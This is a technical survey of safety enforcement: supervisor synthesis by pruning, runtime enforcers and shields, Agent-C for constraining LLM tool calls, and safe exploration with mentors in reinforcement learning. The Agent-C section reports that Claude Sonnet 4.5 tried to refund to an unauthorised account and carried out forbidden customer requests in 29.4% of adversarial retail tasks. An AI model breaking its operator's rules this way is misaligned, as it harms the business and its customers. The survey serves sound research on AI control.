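To find the most permissive supervisor, we can prune the plant. Any safety rules must already be part of the model, for example as states that count as forbidden. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Delete every state from which no path leads to a marked state.
2. Delete every state in which an uncontrollable event leads to a deleted state.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until nothing changes.
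4. Disable every controllable event that leads from a remaining state to a deleted one.

If the starting state disappears, no supervisor will do. Suppose a forklift starts at a dock and completes a round whenever it returns there, so the dock is the only marked state:

| Place | Moves the supervisor can disable | Events it can't disable | Order of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | to corridor, to aisle | none | stays |
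| Corridor | to dock | none | stays |
| Aisle | to bay | none | third |
| Bay | to aisle, to ramp | none | third |
| Ramp | to dock | slip into pit | second |
| Pit | none | none | first |

The pit is ruled out first because nothing leads out of it. The ramp is ruled out next because the forklift may slip from there into the pit and the supervisor can't prevent it. The aisle and the bay lead back to the dock only over the ramp. Without the ramp, they lead only to each other, so they are ruled out too. The supervisor therefore disables a single move, from the dock into the aisle. That move is two places away from the ramp and three from the pit, but after it the forklift can't get back to the dock without risking the pit.

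Repeating step 1 is essential. Ehlers and colleagues give a simplified algorithm that looks for missing paths only at the start. After that, it deletes an unmarked state only if an uncontrollable event, or every event, leads from it to a deleted state. On this map it would keep the aisle and the bay, since each leads to the other, and a forklift that entered the aisle would shuttle between them forever. The standard algorithm, which they also describe, detects this livelock because it looks for blocking states again after each deletion.

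Like the viability kernel, the result is a greatest fixed point. Wonham and Ramadge show in *On the Supremal Controllable Sublanguage of a Given Language* that the calculation ends after finitely many rounds if a finite automaton can describe the behaviour.

Pruning also reproduces the banker's decision if requests are treated as uncontrollable, grants as controllable, and the state in which all three processes have finished as marked. Once P3 holds three units, P1 and P3 could both request their full claims, leaving no path to the marked state. Since the supervisor can't disable requests, pruning works back through them and deletes the state in which P3 has just received its third unit. The supervisor must therefore refuse that grant.

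For a plant with *n* states and a specification with *m* states, the standard algorithm takes time proportional to at most *n*²*m*². This is consistent with the results showing that exact avoidance is hard, because each added process multiplies the number of states. Ten processes with five stages each have almost ten million combinations. Engineers can prune the model before the system starts and store the result, so that the supervisor only has to look up its decisions, but the model must still be small enough to prune.

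### Possible completion and guaranteed completion

Nonblocking is the property AG EF *marked*, so it asks only that completion stay possible, whereas reactive synthesis can require that it be guaranteed.

Ehlers and colleagues show the difference with a system that can move back and forth between states 1 and 2, and can go from either to state 3, where its task is complete. This system is nonblocking without supervision because it can always reach state 3 in one step. But it can also alternate between 1 and 2 forever and never finish. The most permissive nonblocking supervisor doesn't prevent this, because nothing needs to be disabled to make the system nonblocking.

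A nonblocking supervisor must avoid trouble even if the events it can't control happen at the worst moment, which is why the ramp had to be removed. But the path to a marked state may depend on the same kind of event happening at the right moment. In a nonblocking system no history is losing, but some may be only pending, like that of the courier at the locked door.

This is often reasonable. A nonblocking system with finitely many states will reach a marked state with probability 1 if every allowed event has at least some fixed positive chance of happening next, as with the courier whose door opens at random.

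The assumption fails when something outside the system chooses the events and has no reason to help. In *Reactive Supervisory Control of Open Discrete Event Systems*, Partovi and Lin (2018) describe a system that meets the usual nonblocking condition, but that the environment can keep in a livelock by repeating the same input. They argue that systems exposed to an unpredictable environment need a stronger condition, and look for a supervisor by solving a game against that environment.

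If a strategy must guarantee completion, there may no longer be a most permissive one. In the example with three states, a strategy can guarantee completion by forbidding the move from 2 back to 1, provided the system keeps moving. It can also allow ten moves between 1 and 2 before it forbids them, or a thousand, so for each such strategy there is another that allows more. Combining them all, as we did with supervisors, would allow every finite number of moves between 1 and 2, and so would never forbid the next one. The system could then alternate forever, which none of the original strategies allowed. A designer who wants the task completed therefore has to choose a limit, and any limit will forbid some harmless behaviour.

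## What can a monitor prevent when it sees only the past?

The supervisor that kept the forklift out of the aisle had a map of the building, but often nothing comparable is available. A company that runs a downloaded program, or lets a language model use its order system, can't list everything that software might do next. It can still use a *runtime enforcer*, a component that intercepts the software's actions before they take effect and can block, delay, insert or replace them. The enforcer has the rule and the history so far, but no information about what the software will do later.

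An enforcer must meet two requirements. *Soundness* means that everything it lets through obeys the rule. *Transparency* means that it doesn't change program behaviour that already obeys the rule. Either requirement is easy to meet without the other. An enforcer that blocks everything is sound for any rule that permits doing nothing, and one that lets everything through is transparent. The rules an enforcer can enforce while meeting both requirements depend on what it can do to the program's actions.

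### Stopping the program

The simplest enforcer can only stop the program. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes such enforcers as *security automata*. The automaton receives each action just before the program carries it out. If the automaton's current state has a transition for that action, the program proceeds and the automaton moves to its next state. Otherwise, the enforcer terminates the program. For example, two states are enough to stop a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The first state allows everything, and reading a file leads to the second, which has no transition for sending.

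Schneider showed that such enforcers can enforce only safety properties, whose violations always have a bad prefix. The program might end after any step, so every history the enforcer lets through must already obey the rule. Suppose a history breaks the rule but some continuation would repair it. If the enforcer lets it through, the program may end there, so the enforcer is unsound. If the enforcer stops the program, it may cut off a run that would have been correct, so it is not transparent.

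One of Schneider's examples is a seller who must provide a service once a customer has paid. A security automaton can stop the seller from doing anything other than providing the service after the payment, but it can't make the seller provide it. The seller can therefore take the money and do nothing.

Several security automata running together enforce all their rules, because at least one will stop the program before it breaks any of those rules.

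### Holding actions back

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, studied a more powerful enforcer, the *edit automaton*. It can suppress an action, so that nobody outside sees it, and insert actions of its own. It can therefore hold actions back until they form an acceptable sequence and then release them together, much as a database does with a transaction.

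Suppose a graphics program may configure a window as often as it likes, but must then display it before it starts on the next window, and may do nothing else. One run could go like this:

| The program attempts to | The enforcer now holds | The enforcer releases |
|---|---|---|
| configure | configure | nothing |
| configure | configure, configure | nothing |
| display | nothing | configure, configure, display |
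| configure | configure | nothing |
| delete a file | configure, delete a file | nothing |

A security automaton would have had to stop this program at its first step, because the program might have ended there without displaying the window. An edit automaton can wait to see what the program does next. Once the program tries to delete a file, no continuation is acceptable, so in Ligatti and colleagues' construction the automaton releases no further actions. It could instead drop only the deletion and let the program continue, because transparency requires it to preserve only runs that obey the rule throughout.

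This method works for all *infinite renewal* properties, provided that doing nothing is acceptable. A rule is an infinite renewal property if an infinite run obeys it exactly when infinitely many of the run's finite beginnings obey it. In symbols, for every infinite run σ,

*P*(σ) ⇔ {σ′ ⪯ σ | *P*(σ′)} is infinite,

where *P*(σ) means that σ obeys the rule, and σ′ ⪯ σ means that σ′ is a finite beginning of σ.

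The enforcer needs both directions of this condition. It has to release a correct infinite run in full, so it needs infinitely many moments at which everything so far is acceptable. A run can satisfy the rule "the program eventually closes every file it opens" without having them. For example, a program can open files 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3, and so on. It closes every file, but at least one is always open after the first step. The enforcer would therefore hold back the whole run, even though the run is correct.

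The enforcer must also not release an incorrect infinite run in full. Suppose the rule is "the lamp eventually stays on for good", and a finite history counts as acceptable if it ends with the lamp on. If the program keeps switching the lamp on and off forever, the history becomes acceptable each time the lamp comes on, and the enforcer releases whatever actions it is holding. It therefore eventually releases every action in the incorrect run.

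Infinite renewal covers every safety property, some liveness properties (such as "a program that does anything must eventually write an audit record") and some rules that are neither. Ligatti and colleagues found only one way to enforce more rules. If only one acceptable continuation remains, the enforcer can ignore the program and carry out that continuation itself. *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) drew essentially the same boundary using a different classification of rules. *Runtime Enforcement Monitors* (Falcone, Mounier and colleagues, 2011) gave a systematic way to build such an enforcer from an automaton for the rule.

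### The receipt that never comes

Holding an action back works only if the program can carry on as though the action had happened. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption sometimes fails. For example, an enforcer can't hold back an email until it sees how the program handles the reply, because no reply will come until the email is sent. Some actions also have a different effect if they are delayed.

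Suppose the rule is that every payment must have a receipt. In theory, an edit automaton can enforce this by holding each payment until its receipt arrives and then releasing both. But if the shop issues receipts only after it has been paid, the receipt will never arrive, because the automaton is still holding the money. The automaton can't insert the receipt itself, since it can't sign on the shop's behalf. The rule is never broken, but the agent never buys anything. If the shop reliably sends receipts once paid, the agent could have guaranteed its goal by paying, so the automaton itself has put the goal out of reach.

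A weaker rule, "no new payment while an earlier one lacks a receipt", avoids the problem. It is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by blocking the second payment. The agent can then buy things, though one payment may go without a receipt.

Khoury and Hallé (2015), in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, make the assumption explicit by sorting actions into four kinds:

| Kind of action | Can the enforcer block it? | Can the enforcer insert it? | Example |
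|---|---|---|---|
| Controllable | yes | yes | opening a file |
| Suppressible | yes | no | sending an email |
| Insertable | no | yes | an extra delay before handling a request |
| Observable | no | no | a tick of the clock |

To delay an action, the enforcer has to block it now and insert it later, so the method works only for controllable actions. Khoury and Hallé therefore treat infinite renewal as an upper limit on what enforcers can achieve. If an outside shop's receipt depends on the money arriving, the payment is at best suppressible, meaning that the enforcer can block it but can't fake it.

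### Events that nobody can block

An enforcer cannot enforce even some safety properties. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. An enforcer can stop the program, but time still passes, so the wait continues. If the rule counted the program's own steps instead of seconds, stopping the program would be enough to enforce it.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, worked out in 2012 exactly which rules this affects. They consider an enforcer that can stop the program before some actions but can only observe others, and compare two rules:

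- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- The program must deliver within three time units of each request.

Both are safety properties. The enforcer can keep the first by blocking logins until enough time has passed. It can't keep the second, because a tick of the clock breaks that rule. When three units have passed without a delivery, the program has not yet broken the rule, but the enforcer can't prevent the next tick.

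The enforcer could keep the second rule by refusing every request, but this would violate transparency because it would also refuse requests that the program was going to answer in time. It must act by the time a request comes in to prevent a late delivery, and at that moment it can't determine whether the program will deliver. In general, an enforcer that can only stop the program can work only if every violation has a beginning that no continuation can repair and that does not end in an event the enforcer can only observe. Deciding whether an enforcer exists is PSPACE-complete for rules that a finite automaton can describe. It is undecidable for rules given by context-free grammars, which can describe nested structures such as matching brackets.

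A supervisor faces the same difficulty when its forklift may slip into the pit, and solves it by closing the aisle early. This also prevents trips on which the forklift wouldn't have slipped. A transparent enforcer can't do that, so for rules like the delivery deadline, the designer has to decide which of the two requirements to relax.

### Shields

Some systems can't stop or wait. A traffic light has to show something at every moment, and a chip has to produce an output in every clock cycle. For such systems, *Shield Synthesis* by Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a *shield*, which reads a controller's inputs and outputs and immediately replaces a wrong output. The shield doesn't depend on how the controller works, so engineers can attach it to a controller that is too complex to verify.

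The main example is a set of traffic lights where a highway crosses a farm road. The lights must follow three rules: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and both have red for a moment whenever green passes from one road to the other.

To build a shield, an algorithm first deletes every state from which the inputs could force a violation, as one does when calculating a discriminating kernel. The shield has to act when the controller is about to leave the remaining states, which may be before it breaks any rule. Bloem and colleagues illustrate this with a small device that has one input and one output. If the output differs from the input, no rule is broken yet, but the next input alone can cause a violation. Because the shield can change outputs but not inputs, it has to correct the mismatch at once.

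A shield could satisfy all three traffic rules by showing red to both roads forever, so it must also interfere as little as possible. It leaves the controller's outputs unchanged until a violation could become unavoidable, and may then change them for at most *k* steps. If the controller makes a second mistake during those steps, the shield still enforces the rules but may keep changing the outputs for longer than *k* steps.

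In one test, the controller had a fault that made it switch green directly from the farm road to the highway. The shield showed red to both roads for one step and then let the controller continue. Leaving the farm road on green would also have obeyed the rules, but the shield would have had to intervene again in the next step. After a correction like this, the shield can't determine which of the permitted outputs the controller should have given. It tracks all the states those outputs would have led to, and rules some out as the controller produces more outputs.

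Even a small correction can have side effects. In a test with a bus arbiter, a circuit that decides which part of a chip may send data, the shield kept the rule by blocking a transfer that started too early. But the arbiter continued as though the transfer had begun, and waited several cycles for it to end before starting another.

A shield can enforce some deadlines that an enforcer limited to stopping the program can't, because the shield produces outputs itself. For requirements such as "*p* eventually happens", Bloem and colleagues set a time limit of up to 256 steps, which turns the requirement into a safety property. If *p* is an output signal, the shield can switch it on when the limit arrives, but it couldn't do the same if *p* were a delivery of goods.

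The tool built the traffic light shield in a fraction of a second, but it had not finished after an hour for three of nine sets of bus rules.

### When no shield can exist

If the environment can force a violation from the start, no shield can enforce the rules. Ordinary synthesis can then produce a winning strategy for the environment, but that strategy may be too complicated to show a designer what is wrong. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for the shortest series of environment moves that forces a violation.

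In their first example, the environment chooses an integer *x* at each step and the shield answers with an integer *y*. There are two rules:

- If *x* is less than 2, the *next* *y* must be greater than 1.
- If *x* is at least 2, the *present* *y* must be less than *x*.

The environment can win by playing 1 and then 2, because at the second step *y* must be greater than 1 and less than 2, and no integer is. Allowing *y* to be a fraction would fix this, since the shield could then answer 1.5 every time and never break either rule.

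To find such a series of length 2, the method asks a solver whether

∃*x*₀, *x*₁ ∀*y*₀, *y*₁: ¬(φ₀ ∧ φ₁),

where φ₀ and φ₁ are the rules applied at the first and second steps, ignoring any requirement that falls after the second step. If the answer is no, it tries length 3, and so on.

Sometimes the environment can trap the shield only by reacting to its answer. In a second example, the environment begins with 7. If the shield answers with a negative number, its next answer must be greater than 9, and the environment plays 10, which requires an answer below 10. If the shield answers with zero or more, its next answer must be at most 9, and the environment plays 16, which requires an answer above 16. The shield's first answer is legal in either case, but it has no legal second answer.

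The same rules also have an explanation that doesn't depend on the shield's answers, but it takes four steps instead of two. Rodríguez and colleagues let the designer decide which is more useful. They prove that every unrealizable set of safety rules has an explanation whose moves depend on the shield's answers, though it may not have one with a fixed series of moves.

### Agent-C

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as functions that look up an order or issue a refund. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built an enforcer for these calls named Agent-C. Its rule language has five basic forms:

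- *Before*: the agent may make a certain call only if it has already made another.
- *After*: once the agent has made a certain call, it must later make another.
- *Seq*: the agent must make two particular calls in a given order.
- *Forall*: every call to a certain tool must meet a condition.
- *Exists*: at least one call to a certain tool must meet a condition.

Rules can also refer to the results of earlier calls and to the current contents of a database. For example, an agent may open an order only if it has successfully looked up the customer by email and the order belongs to that customer. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this rule in its instructions, but without Agent-C it still tried to send a refund to a different account when a customer asked.

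When the model proposes a call, Agent-C proceeds as follows:

1. It adds the proposed call to the list of calls so far.
2. It translates the list and the rules into a logical formula, and asks a solver whether the list has some finite continuation that obeys every rule.
3. If the solver finds that it does, the call goes ahead. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.
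4. After a fixed number of failed attempts, Agent-C records an error message for the model to read before its next attempt.

If the solver runs out of time, Agent-C also discards the call. This prevents a rule violation but may block an acceptable call.

Checking whether the agent can still satisfy every rule catches more than checking whether it has already broken one. Suppose one rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, and another forbids it from closing the ledger. Opening the ledger breaks neither rule, but afterwards the agent can't satisfy both. The solver finds no acceptable continuation, so Agent-C refuses to open the ledger.

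As in a nonblocking system, however, the continuation only has to exist, and nothing ensures that the model will follow it. When the model tries to finish, Agent-C checks whether the calls made so far obey the rules, and marks the end of the run as safe or as an error. Kamath and colleagues prove that every run with a safe ending obeys the rules. If an agent opens an ordinary file and finishes without closing it, the run ends with an error and the file stays open. For *After*, *Seq* and *Exists* rules, Agent-C can detect that the agent hasn't made a required call, but it doesn't make the call for the agent. A rule also can't require a future call to succeed. It can require the agent to request a receipt after paying, but it can't require the shop to send one.

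Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from a customer service benchmark, in which another language model plays the customer. The table gives percentages of tasks. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the rules.

| Model and setting | Kept the rules, without Agent-C | Kept the rules, with Agent-C | Completed, without Agent-C | Completed, with Agent-C |
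|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0 | 100 | 76.5 | 80.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0 | 100 | 42.0 | 43.5 |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9 | 100 | 71.0 | 73.6 |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3 | 100 | 38.0 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7 | 100 | 25.5 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3 | 100 | 17.3 | 35.8 |

The Agent-C evaluation also included 34 purpose-written tasks in which the customer wants something the rules forbid. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 29.4% of the retail ones without Agent-C, and in none with it. Agent-C made Qwen3-32B about 44% slower on ordinary tasks.

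We would expect the 100% from the proof, provided that the formal rules match the written policy. The completion rates, which are more informative, rose for every model in the table, and most for the weakest, so blocking forbidden calls didn't reduce overall completion. Some of the gain may come from tasks that the agent used to finish by breaking a rule, which didn't count as completions. Still, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Agent-C failed about a fifth of the retail tasks and more than half of the airline tasks while keeping every rule. The totals don't separate tasks that were too hard for the model from tasks that an earlier permitted call had made impossible.

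Agent-C therefore guarantees that the agent keeps the rules, but not that it can still finish its task. A designer could add the task to the rules, for instance by requiring the buyer from the parts example to buy part A or part B at some point. Agent-C would then refuse any call that the rules alone made incompatible with that purchase. But it would still let the buyer spend 60 on the useless part C. The solver can read how much money is left now, but it has no model of how a purchase changes what the buyer can afford later, so it would find a continuation in which the buyer gets part A or part B. The designer could forbid part C by name, but only after working out by hand that buying it leads to a dead end.

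## Can an agent learn which actions are traps without falling into one?

Computing viability kernels and supervisors requires a model of what each action does. An agent without such a model has to learn from experience, and the obvious way to find out whether an action is a trap is to take it.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards it receives as it acts. Researchers often judge such an agent by its *regret*, which is the best strategy's expected total reward minus the agent's expected total reward. Regret is *sublinear* if it grows more slowly than the number of steps *T*, so that the average regret per step tends to zero.

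*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines a *trap* as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow in proportion to time. For example, if a robot earns a reward of 1 for each minute it works but breaks down for good after ten minutes, its regret is 990 after a thousand minutes and 999,990 after a million.

Most guarantees of sublinear regret rely on assumptions that rule out permanent traps. Some assume that the agent returns to its starting point after each *episode*, a setting still used in recent work such as *Asymptotically Optimal Regret for Reinforcement Learning without Horizon Dependence* (2026). Others, including *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025), assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. One can also compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state, but then a trapped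 agent counts as a success. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed to meet such standards in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

### Two doors

Suppose an agent must go through one of two doors. One leads to a room where it earns a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads to a trap, a room where it earns nothing. The agent can't leave either room once it enters. The trap is behind the left door in world 1 and behind the right door in world 2, and the agent can't observe any difference between the two worlds before it goes through a door.

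Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes the left door. The agent has seen the same things in both worlds, so *p* is the same in both. It falls into the trap with probability *p* in world 1 and 1 − *p* in world 2. These probabilities add up to 1, so at least one is one half or more. In that world, the agent's expected regret over *T* steps is at least *T*/2, which is linear in *T*.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses, so a more intelligent agent would do no better than one that tosses a coin. Letting the agent stay outside doesn't help if it earns nothing there. The goal of reaching the good room is achievable in hindsight but not realizable, like the buyer's goal at the closing shop.

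To do better, the agent needs something that the example leaves out:

| What we add | How it helps | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| A way back | The agent can try both doors | Mistakes are recoverable |
| Clues from similar places | The agent can judge a door before opening it | Similar places really do behave alike |
| A mentor | The agent can ask which door to take | The mentor knows, and answers in time |
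| A safe alternative | The agent can decline unfamiliar doors | Declining costs little |

### Exploring only where return is possible

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let an agent explore only as long as it can probably return to its starting state. They compare this to a novice flying a model helicopter, who at first stays low enough to land it safely just by switching it off.

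Suppose someone may recall the agent at a random time. An exploration policy is *δ-safe* if there is a return policy that would then bring the agent home with probability at least δ. This probability accounts for both chance events and the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in.

The same return policy has to work in every world the agent considers possible. As with realizability, it isn't enough for each world to have its own policy that works. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is sure that one of two doors leads back from a place but doesn't know which. Going there is unsafe, because no single return policy picks the right door in both worlds.

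Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. This condition keeps the agent safe but rules out some safe exploration. Their method could explore grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

The agent also needs to start with a belief about how the world might work that lets it use what it learns about one place to judge others, such as a slope it hasn't yet driven onto. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) starts from a set of states known to be safe and assumes that safety varies in a regular way between states. Under that assumption, its algorithm explores everything the agent can safely reach. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) observes that all these methods get their crucial safety information from similarities of this kind.

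Requiring that an agent always be able to return home is a good rule for exploring, but it can prevent the agent from finishing its task. The buyer in the parts example can't get a refund, so if "home" means having the full 100 to spend, a buyer following this rule would never buy anything.

### Why trying everything is dangerous

We could instead ask only that the agent eventually do as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if it does this in every world that a computer could simulate. In the strong version, *V*\*(*h*) − *V*^π(*h*) tends to zero with probability 1, where *h* is the agent's history, *V*\* is the best value still available after *h*, and *V*^π is the value of the agent's policy. In a world with traps, this is much weaker than requiring sublinear regret, because a trapped agent can satisfy it.

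Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show that even this demand is dangerous. Their argument for the strong version runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some sequence of actions, such as driving off a cliff, only a limited number of times, although it keeps getting the chance.
2. There is a possible world that matches everything the agent ever sees, but where one more try would earn the maximum reward forever.
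3. In that world, the agent keeps missing something much better, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore try every such sequence again and again.
5. If each try destroys the agent with probability at least ε, it survives *n* tries with probability at most (1 − ε)^*n*. For ε = 1%, this is below 1% after 500 tries.

The third step assumes that the agent isn't already receiving near-maximum reward forever. The agent can escape destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its freedom before it became unable to destroy itself.

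The conclusion depends on requiring success in every computable world, however far-fetched. A Bayesian agent, which weighs worlds by their probability, can decide that an experiment isn't worth trying. In one of the paper's examples, one action always gives a reward of 1/2, and another gives 0 until some unknown time and always 1 after that. The agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that this time will never come. If it tries the second action at step 100 and gets 0, that probability rises to 102/103, and the agent stops trying the action.

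Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable. Their theorem is therefore a good reason to stop aiming for asymptotic optimality, but it doesn't show that every learning agent will destroy itself. Being Bayesian doesn't make an agent safe. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) note in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* that whether a Bayesian agent avoids traps or heads into them depends on the beliefs it starts with.

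### An adviser who avoids traps

Kosoy lets the agent hand over any step to an adviser and observe the adviser's action. The adviser doesn't have to be very good at the task, as long as it never takes an action that destroys long-term value and, in every state, has at least a small probability of choosing an action that is best in the long run.

The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works and how the adviser behaves. It picks one at random, weighted by probability, and follows that hypothesis's best policy for a while before picking again. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list. If so, the action is safe and the agent takes it. If not, the agent delegates to the adviser. It also drops hypotheses that have become very improbable.

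In the two-door example, the adviser would never go left under one hypothesis and would never go right under the other. The agent therefore delegates the choice to the adviser, sees it take the safe door, and learns which hypothesis is true.

If the agent effectively plans *H* steps ahead, its total regret grows at most like *H*^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most like *H*^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead multiplies the bound on regret by about 1,000 but the bound on delegations by only about 10. The agent can also outperform its adviser, since it learns which of the adviser's safe actions are best. But the proof covers only finitely many states, actions and hypotheses, and one of the hypotheses must be true.

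### Asking a mentor in a world that never repeats

A real agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, so *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) lets the agent transfer what it learns between similar situations. In each of *T* rounds, the agent sees an input *x*, such as a medical scan, and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do.

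Let μ(*x*, *y*) be the probability that action *y* avoids catastrophe on input *x*, given that no catastrophe has happened yet. The product of these probabilities over all *T* rounds is the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. Regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's. The total regret, not just the average per round, must tend to zero as *T* grows, because even one catastrophe in a million rounds would be unacceptable. The share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor must also tend to zero.

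To make use of earlier answers, the agent relies on an assumption called *local generalization*:

|μ(*x*, *m*(*x*)) − μ(*x*, *m*(*x*′))| ≤ *L*‖*x* − *x*′‖,

where *m*(*x*) is the mentor's action on *x*, ‖*x* − *x*′‖ is the distance between the two inputs, and *L* is a constant. If the agent follows advice that the mentor gave for a similar input, the added risk is at most proportional to the distance.

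This isn't enough by itself. The paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks about a share of inputs tending to zero becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the inputs into many small sections and randomly chooses which of two actions is safe in each, so an answer in one section gives the agent no information about the next. The wrong action is harmless at the edges of a section and slightly risky in the middle.

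Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, with inputs spread evenly and *L* = 1. The wrong action then has an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The questions cover at most a tenth of the sections. The agent has to guess in the rest, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes, and its probability of avoiding catastrophe is about *e*^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

The agent can do much better if the mentor's policy has a learnable structure. Plaut and colleagues assume that the policy belongs to a known class with finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the policies in the class can give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers. For example, the class "operate if the tumour is larger than some cutoff" has VC dimension 1, because no cutoff recommends operating on the smaller of two tumours but not the larger. The inputs must also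 not be too concentrated in any small region. If an adversary can choose them freely, the class must have finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter condition.

The agent then proceeds as follows:

1. It gives each candidate policy a weight. Occasionally it asks the mentor at random, and reduces the weight of policies that would have answered differently.
2. For each new input, it picks a policy according to these weights and looks at the action that the policy recommends.
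3. If the mentor has recommended the same action for a sufficiently similar input, the agent takes it.
4. Otherwise it asks the mentor and follows the answer.

The first step limits how often the agent makes mistakes, and the third limits how much regret each mistake can add. Together they make the total regret tend to zero.

### High reward without a way back

The 2024 paper left open whether an agent could learn, in a single attempt, both to avoid catastrophe and to do its job well. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that it can. In the paper's setting, the agent's actions determine which state comes next, the agent cannot get back from some states, and nobody resets it.

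They define regret by running the mentor and the agent separately from the same starting state. If the mentor enters the good room and the agent enters the trap, the agent has to account for the whole difference. Under the same assumptions about what the agent can learn, and with local generalization applied to the chances of reaching each next state, both regret and the number of questions grow at most like

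*T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)),

ignoring constants and logarithms. Here *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. The exponent is below 1, so both grow more slowly than time.

The proof splits regret into two parts. The first is how much worse the agent's actions are than the mentor's in the states the agent visits, and the second is how much worse those states are than the ones the mentor would have visited. A single wrong step can add up to *T* to the second part, because the agent may never get back to where the mentor would be. But the earlier method already makes the total risk of such a step shrink like *T*^(−1/(2*n*+2)). Multiplying this risk by *T* gives the bound above.

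This is a strong theoretical result, but the growth rate is discouraging when states are complicated:

| Dimensions | Questions as a share of a million steps | Steps before the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 10% | 10^12 |
| 10 | 53% | 10^44 |

These figures come from the growth rate alone, with all constants set to 1, so they don't predict what a particular agent would need. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear for large *n* and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent a set of examples to start with, so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

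### Does the mentor know?

These results compare the agent with its mentor, so an agent whose mentor falls into traps can have low regret and still fall into them. The 2024 paper suggests that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use AI for the task.

The mentor doesn't have to recognise every danger, though. Cohen and colleagues argue that people may avoid some very dangerous sequences of actions just because those sequences are complicated and unfamiliar. In such cases, a mentor who shows the agent what to do can keep it safe from a danger that a mentor who only vetoes bad proposals would miss. But the mentor must also cope with situations the agent has created, and a mentor who stays out of trouble when acting alone may not be able to recover from those.

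### Do similar states behave alike?

Plaut and colleagues give the example of spots on an X-ray. Spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description of the scans would have to place the two far apart. For a software agent, "delete the folder named old" and "delete the folder named gold" differ by one letter, but one could destroy the company's accounts. The distance between actions has to reflect their effects, which are much of what the agent is trying to learn.

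The agent needs only the distance from the present state to the nearest relevant earlier one, not the full description. But the proof requires the agent to calculate this distance perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody knows how to build.

Ebtekar and Cohen measure novelty without using distances. A moment is novel if a short computer program could read the history so far and stop at exactly that point, as a program for "the first time the agent deletes a backup" would. Their agent believes that rewards could fall as low as −*L*, although actual rewards lie between 0 and 1. (The penalty *L* is unrelated to the constant in local generalization.) After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from anything new and a lot to lose. If the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors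 also take over at random times, less and less often, so that the agent can learn from them.

They prove that if *L* is at least 2^(*K*+*C*), the agent's own policy never causes an event before a mentor has caused it. Here *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event, and *C* is a constant. Each extra bit needed to describe a disaster therefore doubles the penalty required.

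The agent also has sublinear regret compared with its best mentor, but Ebtekar and Cohen measure this regret from the agent's own history, so without the other theorem it would not protect against traps. That protection also keeps the agent from harmless new things, including successes that no mentor could achieve. Nobody can run the agent as defined, because its beliefs are not computable.

### Is there time to ask?

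In all these models, the environment stays the same until the mentor answers. But if a car heading for a wall has barely enough room to stop, coasting for a second while the mentor thinks may make a crash unavoidable. An agent with a slow mentor has to ask before the situation becomes urgent, or do something safe while it waits.

There may also be too few mentors for all the systems in use. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor but can always abstain, for a reward of 0. If it acts, it can earn at most 1 but lose any amount. It knows that acting is worthwhile in one familiar situation, and that rewards change at a limited rate as situations become less familiar.

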